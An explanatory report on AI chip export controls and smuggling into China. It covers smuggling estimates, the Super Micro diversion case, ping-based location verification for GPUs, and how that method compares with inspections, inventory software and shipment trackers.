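# Security features for AI chips and how governments decide which chips they cover

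## AI chips, export controls and the smuggling problem

Security features for AI chips are functions in a processor's hardware or software that help show where the processor is, or that nobody has tampered with it. Governments want them mainly to enforce export controls. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, but its officials have few ways to track a chip once a foreign buyer has it. Smugglers have probably moved several hundred thousand of these chips into China, and some lawmakers now want to use security features in the chips as one way to detect smuggling.

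### From the designer to the data center

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first used to draw video game graphics. Export rules target chips used in data centers. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, these chips differ from consumer GPUs in their capacity for parallel calculation, their high memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory) and their specialized AI circuits. Other AI chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100. The newer H200 and Blackwell generation (B200, B300) are more powerful.

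Companies that sell AI chips under their own name rarely manufacture them. Nvidia, for example, designs its GPUs and pays a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, to produce them. One foundry, Taiwan's TSMC, made over 90 percent of the world's advanced chips as of 2023, according to CSIS. A server maker such as Super Micro or Dell then builds the chips into computers, often eight to a machine. Some very large customers buy directly from Nvidia or the server maker. Many others buy from a reseller, which bought from a distributor, which bought from the server maker. The final buyer, which runs the machine, is called the end user.

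The trade in AI chips suits smugglers because each resale is another chance to divert the chips, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explained in an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). Foreign factories make most of the chips that American firms sell abroad, so American law enforcement is poorly placed to detect or stop diversions.

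### What the rules require

An export control is a legal rule against sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without permission, called a license. For AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules, grants or refuses licenses and investigates violations. A license covers only certain places, users and uses. Diversion means moving an exported chip to a place or user the license doesn't cover.

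An exporter checking whether a product needs a license starts with its Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics, the A for equipment and components, and the last three digits for the particular entry. Computers that contain such chips fall under 4A090. Whether a chip belongs in the category depends on performance thresholds. The license requirement also depends on the destination. The same GPU may need a license for China and none for a customer in a third country, which is why smugglers invent customers there.

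American export rules also apply after goods leave the United States. A re-export is a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another, and it generally needs a license if a direct export from the United States to the final destination would need one. The rules also cover many foreign-made products that depend on American technology, so a Malaysian firm that sends Taiwanese-made Nvidia GPUs to Shenzhen without a required license breaks American law. Chinese police have no reason to intervene, because selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing power.

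BIS looks for violations in trade and licensing data, intelligence reports, industry tips and companies' voluntary admissions, and its officers visit foreign buyers to conduct end-use checks. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reports in its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) that exporters must trace end users down the supply chain, but it still finds gaps in enforcement. The weak point in this tracing is that exporters rely mostly on what their customers choose to tell them about later buyers.

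Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, wrote in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. Erich Grunewald, then at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described the usual pattern in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the GPUs legally. Someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears, so an inspector who arrives later may find nobody to question. Congress raised BIS's budget by 23 percent for fiscal 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, but extra inspectors still need to know where to look.

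### How many chips smugglers have moved

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) calls the diversion of AI chips to China "indisputable" and its exact volume unknown. In October 2025, a Houston businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling. They and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's 2025 claim that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion is no longer tenable.

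The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) forecast that Chinese buyers could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried. Two years later, CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Grunewald and Fist extrapolated from known cases, multiplying a guess at the number of vendors in China's gray market by a guess at how much each one sells. They relied largely on news reports. According to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), six news outlets had independently found large-scale smuggling, including a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s.

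Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, then used the CNAS figure as the starting point for a projection through 2025. Epoch AI dates this projection to April 2025. In April 2026, Epoch AI published its own estimate and compared it with the other two. The numbers below are medians, with 90 percent intervals in parentheses. The yearly medians do not add up exactly to the median of the total.

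| Period | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 chips (17,000–772,000), CNAS | 169,000 chips (66,000–440,000) |
| 2025 | 216,000 chips (123,000–388,000), ChinaTalk | 280,000 chips (110,000–751,000) |
| Both years | 378,000 chips (191,000–1,012,000), ChinaTalk | 466,000 chips (211,000–1,086,000) |

The figure of "over 450,000" chips for 2024 and 2025, which Tavenner cites without naming its author, most likely comes from the bottom right of that table. Another published figure, 660,000, is the same Epoch AI estimate in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, and on Epoch AI's figures a B200 counts as about two and a half.

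Epoch AI estimated its total in two ways. For the first, its researchers counted the chips in every public allegation of diversion from 2024 and 2025, about 157,000 in all. They reduced that count to allow for false allegations and shipments that may never have arrived, then scaled it up to allow for undetected smuggling. For the second, they used evidence on resale and followed CNAS in multiplying the number of vendors by sales per vendor. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. This rough agreement is only somewhat reassuring, because some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence.

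The intervals are wide because the estimates are scaled up using a detection rate that nobody knows. If investigators have found 200,000 diverted chips, the total is 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and 2 million at 10 percent. Epoch AI's main range for the rate runs from 10 to 80 percent, with a median of 25. Its researchers used tax evasion and corporate fraud as guides because chip smuggling has no track record of its own. The resale estimate is no more certain. For 2024, the model allows for 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, which gives a total of anywhere from under 8,000 chips to 1.8 million. The simulation seldom combines both extremes, but the spread gives an idea of how little the reporting establishes.

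Another weakness is that two cases make up roughly nine tenths of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. One involves servers from Super Micro, and the other involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia could account for about 86,000 of them at the company's sites. The missing 50,000 may be in China, or some of them may be in a warehouse. In Epoch AI's model, Megaspeed's contribution could be as low as zero.

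Even Epoch AI's lower bound of 211,000 smuggled chips over two years exceeds the tens of thousands a year that CNAS predicted in 2023. C4ADS (2026) reported in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through university purchases and transshipment in Southeast Asia, among other routes.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with diverting Super Micro servers to China: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. The servers at issue were worth about $2.5 billion.

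The indictment, as summarized by the trade outlet CFO Dive, alleges that servers went to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and from there to a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors say this company, the customer on paper, ordered far more machines than it could store or use. They say a logistics firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

The defendants allegedly set out thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of the machines that were already gone, to satisfy Super Micro's compliance staff. Before a Commerce Department inspection, someone used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and move them onto other boxes and servers.

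Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges and is awaiting trial, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Chang is at large. On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a fourth man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, whom they describe as a fugitive. They allege that Shao used his own companies as a front to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Epoch AI's estimates had treated Megaspeed and the Super Micro affair as separate cases with separate suppliers, but if the allegation is true, some of the same chips may be counted in both.

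Even in this case, it is unclear how much reached China. In Epoch AI's reading, the March indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth of servers arrived, in April and May of 2025, but other passages imply that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did.

### What a chip can say for itself

An identity built into a chip's silicon is much harder to move than a sticker, which comes off with a hair dryer. Most proposals for chip security start from such an identity, and they share a small set of terms.

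Firmware is the low-level software stored on a device that starts and controls its hardware. The manufacturer can often update it after sale. A cryptographic key is a long string of digits used to encrypt, decrypt or sign data. Signing uses a private key, which the device keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may hold. The device computes a digital signature from a message and its private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature came from that private key and that nobody has altered the message since. Attestation is a signed statement by which a device proves its identity or state, such as which firmware it is running.

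Grunewald told Transformer that recent Nvidia GPUs can already attest to their identity. James Petrie, a chip security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that the secret key is on the die (the piece of silicon), according to Nvidia's public documents, and that it is very small and hard to remove.

An inspector who required a signed statement from each GPU would have had a better chance of detecting the dummy servers, because a non-working replica cannot sign anything. A determined smuggler might still forward the request over the internet to the real chip in China and return its answer. The signature would be genuine and would identify the chip, but it would not show where the chip was.

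Any rule requiring security features on AI chips raises the questions of what a feature can prove about a chip after it has left the seller, and which chips must have one. Congress has taken up both questions in the Chip Security Act, which negotiators included in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the annual defense bill released on 8 December.

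## Ping-based location verification

Ping-based location verification estimates the maximum distance to a chip by timing its response to a ping, a short message that prompts another computer to reply. A smuggler who forwards an inspector's ping to a GPU in China has to wait for the answer to travel back, and that delay shows up in the round-trip time. The method can give good evidence that a chip is still near its approved data center, but it is much worse at finding a chip that has left.

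### How a check works

Brass and Aarne proposed the method for AI chips in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published in 2024. An unsigned outline with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven professors and adds engineering detail. Each check needs a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place. The steps are:

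1. The landmark server and the chip open an encrypted connection.
2. The server generates a random number (the challenge), sends it to the chip and starts a timer.
3. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and returns the signature.
4. The server stops the timer and checks the signature with the chip's public key.
5. The server converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

The challenge has to be new every time. If smugglers could predict it, they could have the chip sign answers in advance and store them on a computer beside the landmark. Only the server times the exchange, so the chip doesn't need an accurate clock.

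Most GPUs can't contact a landmark on their own, so the CPU, the general-purpose processor in the same machine, relays the messages. The CPU must not be able to sign anything on the GPU's behalf, or someone could ship the GPU to China and leave the CPU behind to answer the pings.

The conversion from time to distance is simple. A signal in fiber-optic cable travels at about two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, or 200 km per millisecond (ms). In a round trip of *t* milliseconds it can cover at most 200*t* km. Only half of that is the outward journey, so the distance *d* between server and chip, in kilometers, has an upper limit:

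*d* ≤ (200 × *t*) / 2 = 100 × *t*

Each millisecond of round-trip time allows for at most 100 km between the landmark and the chip. If a landmark in Singapore receives a valid reply within 3 ms, the chip is at most 300 km away. The area within 300 km includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia, so the reply doesn't prove that the chip is in Singapore. It rules out Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 ms.

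Several landmarks can ping the same chip. Each landmark's result places the chip within a circle around that landmark, so the chip must be where all the circles overlap. The unsigned outline suggests that each landmark send about 20 pings and keep the fastest result. Congestion can only lengthen a trip, so the fastest reply gives the tightest limit on the chip's distance.

The time a chip takes to sign also counts as distance. If signing takes 5 ms, the circle's radius grows by 500 km. Engineers could subtract the usual signing time, but then anyone who signed faster than usual would look closer than they were.

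### Why a slow reply proves little

A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is near the landmark, because no signal can travel faster than light. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because replies can be delayed for reasons other than distance. A reply that takes 30 ms might come from Shenzhen, or from a data center that really is in Singapore but has a bad connection.

Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that smugglers can route pings through proxies, which are computers that forward other machines' traffic. Smugglers can do this, but forwarding makes the trip longer, so a proxy can only make a chip look farther away than it is, unless it has the chip's key.

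IAPS worked through an example with real ping times, in which a Japanese company buys a chip and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. If the company installs the chip in Tokyo, the round trip takes 9.33 ms, which puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka and outside China. If the company resells it to a buyer in Shanghai, the round trip takes 48.48 ms, which only puts the chip within 4,848 km of Osaka. That limit is more than three times the real distance, and the circle covers all of Japan and most of China. A regulator can't locate the chip from the second result, but has reason to investigate because the company has failed to show that the chip is still in Japan.

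The limit of 100 km per millisecond assumes that the signal travels through fiber. Radio and laser links can come close to the speed of light in a vacuum, which raises the limit to 150 km. The Singapore result still holds, because the circle grows only to 450 km and a reply from Shenzhen would still take more than 17 ms. The Tokyo result is less certain, because the circle grows to about 1,400 km, which just reaches Shanghai. After some experiments with real ping times, IAPS thought that chips at their declared locations might fail this stricter test more than half the time.

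### Detours, landmarks and false alarms

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. In one of IAPS's examples, data from Moscow travels 11,050 km to reach New York, which is about 7,500 km away. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 ms, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is roughly nine times as far from Seoul. For a 356 ms round trip, the formula gives a maximum distance of 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are that far apart, so the measurement can't rule out any location.

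The obvious remedy is to put landmarks close to the chips. If the nearest restricted territory is *B* km from a landmark, a reply must arrive within *B*/100 ms to rule that territory out. Singapore is far enough from restricted territory that a landmark there can allow a fair amount of delay. A landmark in Gdansk, Poland, is only about 100 km from the Russian city of Kaliningrad, so it would need a reply within about 1 ms. Few connections are direct enough for that unless the landmark is very close to the chip.

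IAPS therefore recommended only a few landmarks each for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia, it suggested about one per major city or subregion. In 2024, it estimated a worldwide total of several dozen landmarks, but a later IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, was 100 to 500. Operators could rent many of them from cloud companies, preferably in data centers with a direct connection to the chip owner's internet provider.

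Engineers can also replace the physical limit with a statistical one. The landmarks ping each other across known distances, and engineers draw a curve that about 95 percent of the measurements stay below. This produces smaller circles and fewer failures, but it weakens the guarantee. An unusually direct private line could carry a reply faster than the curve predicts and make a distant chip look closer. IAPS thinks well-funded adversaries could do this. Even a private line can't carry a reply faster than the physical limit allows, so a cautious regulator would want both the physical and the statistical estimates.

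False alarms are likely to be the main practical problem. *AI Compute Governance*, a post that tries out the method in a few exercises, also warns that false positives could be frequent. If 1 percent of chips in their reported locations failed a check, a fleet of 100,000 would produce 1,000 false alarms. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the pattern persists. That would deal with temporary congestion, but it wouldn't help an honest operator whose internet provider always uses a roundabout route. The operator's data center would keep failing until someone added a closer landmark or checked it in another way.

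Estimates of the method's accuracy vary a lot, largely because they assume different landmark networks:

- IAPS gives a range of about 10 to 1,000 km.
- CSET puts accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).
- CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, gives a figure of about 50 miles (80 km).
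- Kohls and Diaz (2022) achieved a median error under 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, according to the unsigned outline.
- Sheng, Sevani and colleagues (2024), in *BFT-PoLoc*, located computers within 100 km across much of the area they tested. They used 450 landmarks in the United States.

The last two results come from ordinary internet-connected computers, whose owners had no reason to cheat. With an error of 100 km, a ping test can distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen but not Gdansk from Kaliningrad.

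One advantage of low accuracy is privacy. Tao Burga told AI Frontiers that the method would reveal nothing about what a customer does with a chip, "not even where exactly the chip is". This matters to the debate over whether location checks are a backdoor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for secure hardware in AI devices, describes a more private version in which the device could time the pings itself, without identifying itself to the landmark, and report only that it is in a permitted area.

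### Chips that don't reply

A chip can only answer a ping when it has power and a network connection. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the method therefore can't detect diversion while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Once chips are installed, the data center still has to cooperate, because ordinary firewalls block pings from outside.

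A buyer of smuggled chips will probably never let them contact a landmark. Officials would have to treat a lack of contact as a possible sign of smuggling, but many legally held chips would also make no contact because they are spares, have broken down, or run in secure facilities with no internet connection. Those facilities would need on-site audits or some other check.

Interpreting a chip's failure to answer a ping requires a registry that lists each chip, its owner and its intended location. The unsigned outline would also require owners to report when they resell or retire a chip. CSET's report recommends making one body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even if the chip changes owners several times. That body could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party.

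The Super Micro case shows how this might help. If the customer named on the paperwork had been required to bring every server online at its declared address, thousands of missing replies would have given investigators a reason to look sooner, even though pings could not have tracked the unmarked boxes to China.

### Stolen keys and dishonest landmarks

The method depends on the signing key staying inside the chip. If someone extracts the key, any computer near the landmark can answer in the chip's place quickly enough to pass the check. How hard the key is to extract depends on the chip's tamper resistance.

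In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by measurable quirks of its hardware instead of a stored key. In small tests, their proof of concept re-identified GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy, but a real system would have to tell apart hundreds of thousands of nearly identical chips.

An attacker could also take over a landmark and falsify its measurements. Sheng and colleagues designed their system to stay accurate when some landmarks report false measurements, as long as most are reliable. Landmarks inside a restricted country would be easier for its government to access. CSET also raises concerns about conflicts of interest and recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers.

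CSET still judges that the most robust and feasible option is a central ping system with physical inspections to follow up leads. It considers this combination more cost-effective than inspections alone, but also warns of "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. These judgments are compatible, since a system that smugglers can evade may still be worth having if evasion costs them money and sometimes exposes them.

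### GPS and network-based methods

GPS seems simpler and can locate a device to within 3 to 100 meters, but it is hard to use in data centers, which are full of metal and electrical interference and have walls that satellite signals often can't get through. The signals are also easy to fake because civilian GPS has no encryption. Researchers built one working attack for about $200, according to IAPS. Because the chip calculates its position from the signals it receives, a convincing fake can make it report a false location even if no one has tampered with the chip.

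The unsigned outline suggests using the authenticated signals of Galileo, the European satellite system, as an extra check for data centers near a border. Owners would have to install antennas. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also considers timing signals sent over satellite networks, which would require antennas and a paid satellite service.

Network-topology methods infer a device's location from its IP address (the number that identifies its internet connection), nearby Wi-Fi networks or cell towers. Wi-Fi and cell-tower methods are often accurate to within 50 to 500 meters in cities, but they would typically need an antenna on the chip, and attackers can fake the signals. An IP address is easier to collect, but a virtual private network (VPN) can make traffic appear to come from somewhere else.

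Pings are far less precise than either method, but a faraway chip can't easily fake a fast reply. This trade-off is usually acceptable for export controls, because the main question is which country a chip is in.

Some engineers would rather check a chip's neighbors. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a version in which machines regularly confirm that the others around them are still there. A smuggler would have to move the whole "neighborhood" at once, which would make it harder to remove a few servers from a large site. But some smugglers already ship entire clusters, and the check alone can't show where a cluster has gone.

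### Tests on AI chips

Developers have demonstrated a ping-based system on Nvidia's H100, a chip that smugglers trade in. According to Transformer, the demonstration used servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial cloud service, as landmarks. This suggests that a basic landmark network wouldn't need new buildings or special machines. Neither Transformer nor Avellar and Grunewald, who call the prototype "rudimentary", give a measured accuracy for it, so it's unclear how precisely the system can locate a chip.

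*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test of the distance method by other researchers on a cloud GPU. They collected timings from 169 internet probes, used the speed of light to draw a circle around each probe, and treated any claimed location outside the circles' overlap as false. They identified the chip by a hardware fingerprint, so the experiment tested the distance method more than the signing protocol.

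One of the 169 probes reported a round-trip time of less than a millisecond, though its registered location was much too far away for that. The probe was likely registered at the wrong address, and the researchers' method discarded the result. An error like this is harmless among 169 probes but could ruin an estimate based on only two or three landmarks.

Rejecting a wrong address is easier than catching an operator who interferes with the ping timings. A test of whether a system rejects wrong addresses is therefore weak evidence of how a worldwide system would perform against smugglers.

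Companies can verify chip locations more easily in buildings they control. Two people familiar with Google's operations told Reuters in 2025 that, for security reasons, the company monitors where the chips in its data centers are, including the AI chips it designs. Google knows where its data centers are and has no reason to falsify its chips' locations, so its experience doesn't show whether the same monitoring would work in a customer's data center.

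### Nvidia's software and Foster's account

Nvidia acknowledged in 2025 that it could technically develop software that transmits limited data, including a chip's location. That December, it confirmed that it was building such software, now named Fleet Intelligence. Data center operators install it to monitor the health and inventory of their GPUs. The software also estimates location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. An Nvidia official said only that its accuracy was comparable to that of other internet-based services. The company planned to publish the code so that outside researchers could examine it.

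The location feature was to come first to Blackwell chips, which have more security features than earlier generations, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. The feature was optional, which limited its value against smuggling because the customers BIS is worried about probably wouldn't opt in.

Industry groups argued that Congress shouldn't require location verification. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking mandates in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

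Rep. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the act, gave a different account in November. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately said the company could implement the measures, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this."

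This is a supporter's recollection of private conversations. Foster said Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Still, the account fits what the company had already said in public and the product it was offering. Nvidia can clearly build the feature. The trade association has a better case if it doubts that the feature would work well worldwide against people trying to defeat it, since nobody has published a test of that.

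On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence software. The software already covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, and customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It relies on data from the servers as well as communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

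The requirement makes the software much more useful, because it will reach companies that might not have volunteered to use it. But Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia gave no start date. The rule also covers only one type of customer. If Nvidia keeps using its own servers for the timing, it will be checking the customers it profits from, which is the kind of conflict of interest CSET wants to avoid.

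### Where a chip is and who uses it

Hoefer also makes a stronger objection than the one about proxies, which is that pings can't show who is using a chip. The pings would look the same whether a GPU in a Singapore data center ran cloud services for an American company or belonged to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. A Chinese company can also rent computing power abroad without smuggling any chips.

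Verifying a chip's location doesn't show who is using it remotely, and the method's supporters mostly accept this. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* explicitly excludes remote cloud use from its scope. Avellar and Grunewald treat a chip's location, its user's identity and the purpose of its work as separate things to verify. They recommend stricter background checks on customers to verify users, and suggest audits of how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer. The Commerce Department has separate rules on remote access, which Nvidia says it is implementing worldwide.

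Location still matters because export licenses depend on it and it affects what the United States can do next. If a restricted company is renting GPUs in Singapore, the cloud provider can close its account, and inspectors can visit the site if the local government agrees. Once the same GPUs are in Shenzhen, neither is likely.

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had GPUs missing from its sites. Regular pings might have shown this much earlier, but they would not have shown who was renting the company's other GPUs.

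## Inspections, inventories and shipment trackers compared with pings

Several older methods exist for checking on exported chips. An inspector can visit the data center, ask the owner to mail in some chips, or look at the racks over a video link. A seller can collect reports from inventory software or accept the customer's written assurance, and investigators can hide a tracker in a crate. Most of the other methods cost less than a visit but are easier to cheat.

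The CSET report *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares pings with physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and the GPS and network methods. Feldgoise told Tavenner that they judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In the ordinary sense of those words, an outsider must be able to check the result, which must be precise enough to use and hard to fake, and officials must be able to repeat the check.

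Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. All the other methods fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. The researchers recommend that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four, which currently means physical inspections or pings.

### Site visits and advance notice

In an on-site inspection, someone goes to the address on the export paperwork, counts the machines and compares their serial numbers with the seller's records. The inspector may work for BIS, the exporter or an outside auditor. Nvidia already does some of this and has said it will keep verifying shipments at customers' sites, according to Voltgrid News. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes these visits as a complement to the tracking software.

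Unlike a ping, a visit lets an inspector see which building the chips are in, whether the machines are running, and whether the company looks like a real business. But these findings hold only for the day of the visit.

Inspections are weak when the customer knows the date in advance, because the site only has to look right on that day. The Super Micro defendants allegedly moved serial-number stickers onto other machines before a Commerce Department inspection, and BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* lists non-working replica servers among the known ways to pass an audit. A smuggler could also borrow real servers from another site for the day, or wait until the inspection is over to move the chips. If inspectors come every January, a smuggler who moves chips in February has eleven months before anyone looks for them.

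Surprise also lets inspectors check fewer servers. Suppose a site should have 1,000 servers and 100 of them are missing. An inspector who picks 20 at random on arrival has about an 88 percent chance of choosing at least one of the missing servers (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the customer learns beforehand which 20 the inspector will choose, the chance is close to zero, because the customer can make sure those 20 are there. The inspector also has to test the chosen servers, since a good replica will pass a quick visual check.

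Surprise inspections are hard to arrange abroad because American inspectors generally need the local government's cooperation, and asking for it takes time and lets more people know that a visit is coming.

### Mail-in and video inspections

In a mail-in inspection, the owner removes selected chips and sends them to an examiner, who can test them thoroughly. This should expose a replica, but receiving a genuine chip shows only that the owner could get hold of it. A smuggler in Shenzhen could send a GPU to a partner in Singapore, who would mail it to the examiner and return it to Shenzhen afterward. The owner also loses the use of the chip while it is away, which limits how often anyone could demand an inspection.

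A video inspection is quicker than a visit. Avellar and Grunewald describe walkthroughs in which the auditor directs the camera, so that the customer can't just play a prepared recording. The auditor might ask to see the back of a particular rack or have someone pull out a server. But they consider video easier to stage than a visit and warn that a cheat could use AI to generate a fake feed. Even genuine footage doesn't prove where the chips are, because data centers look much alike and a picture of a serial number doesn't show which country it is in.

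### Inventory software and company attestation

Inventory software keeps a running list of an operator's GPUs. It runs continuously and costs very little per chip. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, for example, is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring program to qualify as official Nvidia partners. This requirement gives them a commercial reason to cooperate, although a smuggler's front company may not care about partner status.

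The operator controls the computers that send the reports, so a dishonest operator can keep listing machines that left months ago unless each GPU signs its own entry. Fleet Intelligence does use signed statements, but Voltgrid News, citing Tech Times, reports that Nvidia supports them only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. The Hsu case involved older chips, H100s and H200s. Fleet Intelligence also uses communication delays, which makes it partly a ping system, so it can't be judged solely by CSET's assessment of inventory tools.

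An inventory is more useful if the government has a list to check it against. In 2025 CNAS recommended that BIS require companies to report every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled AI chip. BIS would then know whom to ask about a particular GPU, though the reports could be false.

Company attestation, in which a company periodically confirms in writing that its chips are where they should be, relies even more on the customer's honesty. In May 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang said buyers "monitor themselves very carefully". On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

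An assurance is worth more from a large cloud provider, which risks prosecution and its future supply of chips if it lies to BIS, than from a shell company that can sign anything and disappear. BIS's validated end user program, which it opened to data centers in 2024, uses this difference. Four federal departments vet the operator, which can then receive chips under a general authorization instead of a separate license for each shipment. The operator's home government may also have to give security assurances and help arrange on-site reviews, according to Capacity Media's *New rules could boost Nvidia's sales to China under strict oversight*. Those agreements would partly solve the access problem.

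According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a later version of the program also required applicants to be able to verify that chips had not left the intended country, and BIS named delay-based checks as one possible way to do this. But the same rules let a company in many countries receive up to 1,700 H100-class chips a year, worth about $42.5 million, without a license, so BIS required proof from operators it had vetted but not from small, unfamiliar buyers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind those rules.

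### Trackers hidden in shipments

In August 2025, Reuters reported, citing two people with direct knowledge of the practice, that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in shipments of advanced chips that they thought were likely to be diverted to China by smugglers. The trackers went only into selected shipments already under investigation, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control*. Reuters couldn't establish how many trackers there were or who placed them, but it named BIS, Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI as possible participants. Dell said it was unaware of any government trackers in its shipments, and Nvidia said it didn't put secret tracking devices in its products.

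A shipment tracker can report while the chips are in transit, when they have no power and can't answer a ping. The older method was to have employees follow the chips and account for every sealed crate, which Semiconductor Engineering calls expensive and open to abuse.

A shipment tracker shows where the chips are only while it stays with them. In the Super Micro case, a logistics firm allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes, so a tracker in the original packaging would have stayed behind. Investigators would have learned where the servers were repacked, a valuable lead, but not where they went next. A tracker inside a server would have kept showing the server's location until someone found the tracker or its battery ran out.

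Trackers are also hard to use on every shipment. According to Reason, which cites *United States v. Jones* (2012), the government needs a warrant or the company's consent to attach one. In that case, the Supreme Court treated attaching a GPS device to a suspect's car as a search. Smugglers would also look for trackers if they knew every crate had one. The method suits a few suspicious shipments, while CSET's comparison covers routine checks on chips after delivery.

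### CSET's cost simulation

CSET's researchers then compared the cost-effectiveness of the two methods that met their criteria, pings and physical inspections. They simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modeling what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Physical inspections didn't detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario.

The ten million scenarios are combinations of assumptions, and nobody has observed either method working against smugglers on a large scale. Pings came out ahead in every scenario, so their advantage doesn't depend on one favorable setting, but a value outside the range the researchers tried could still reverse it.

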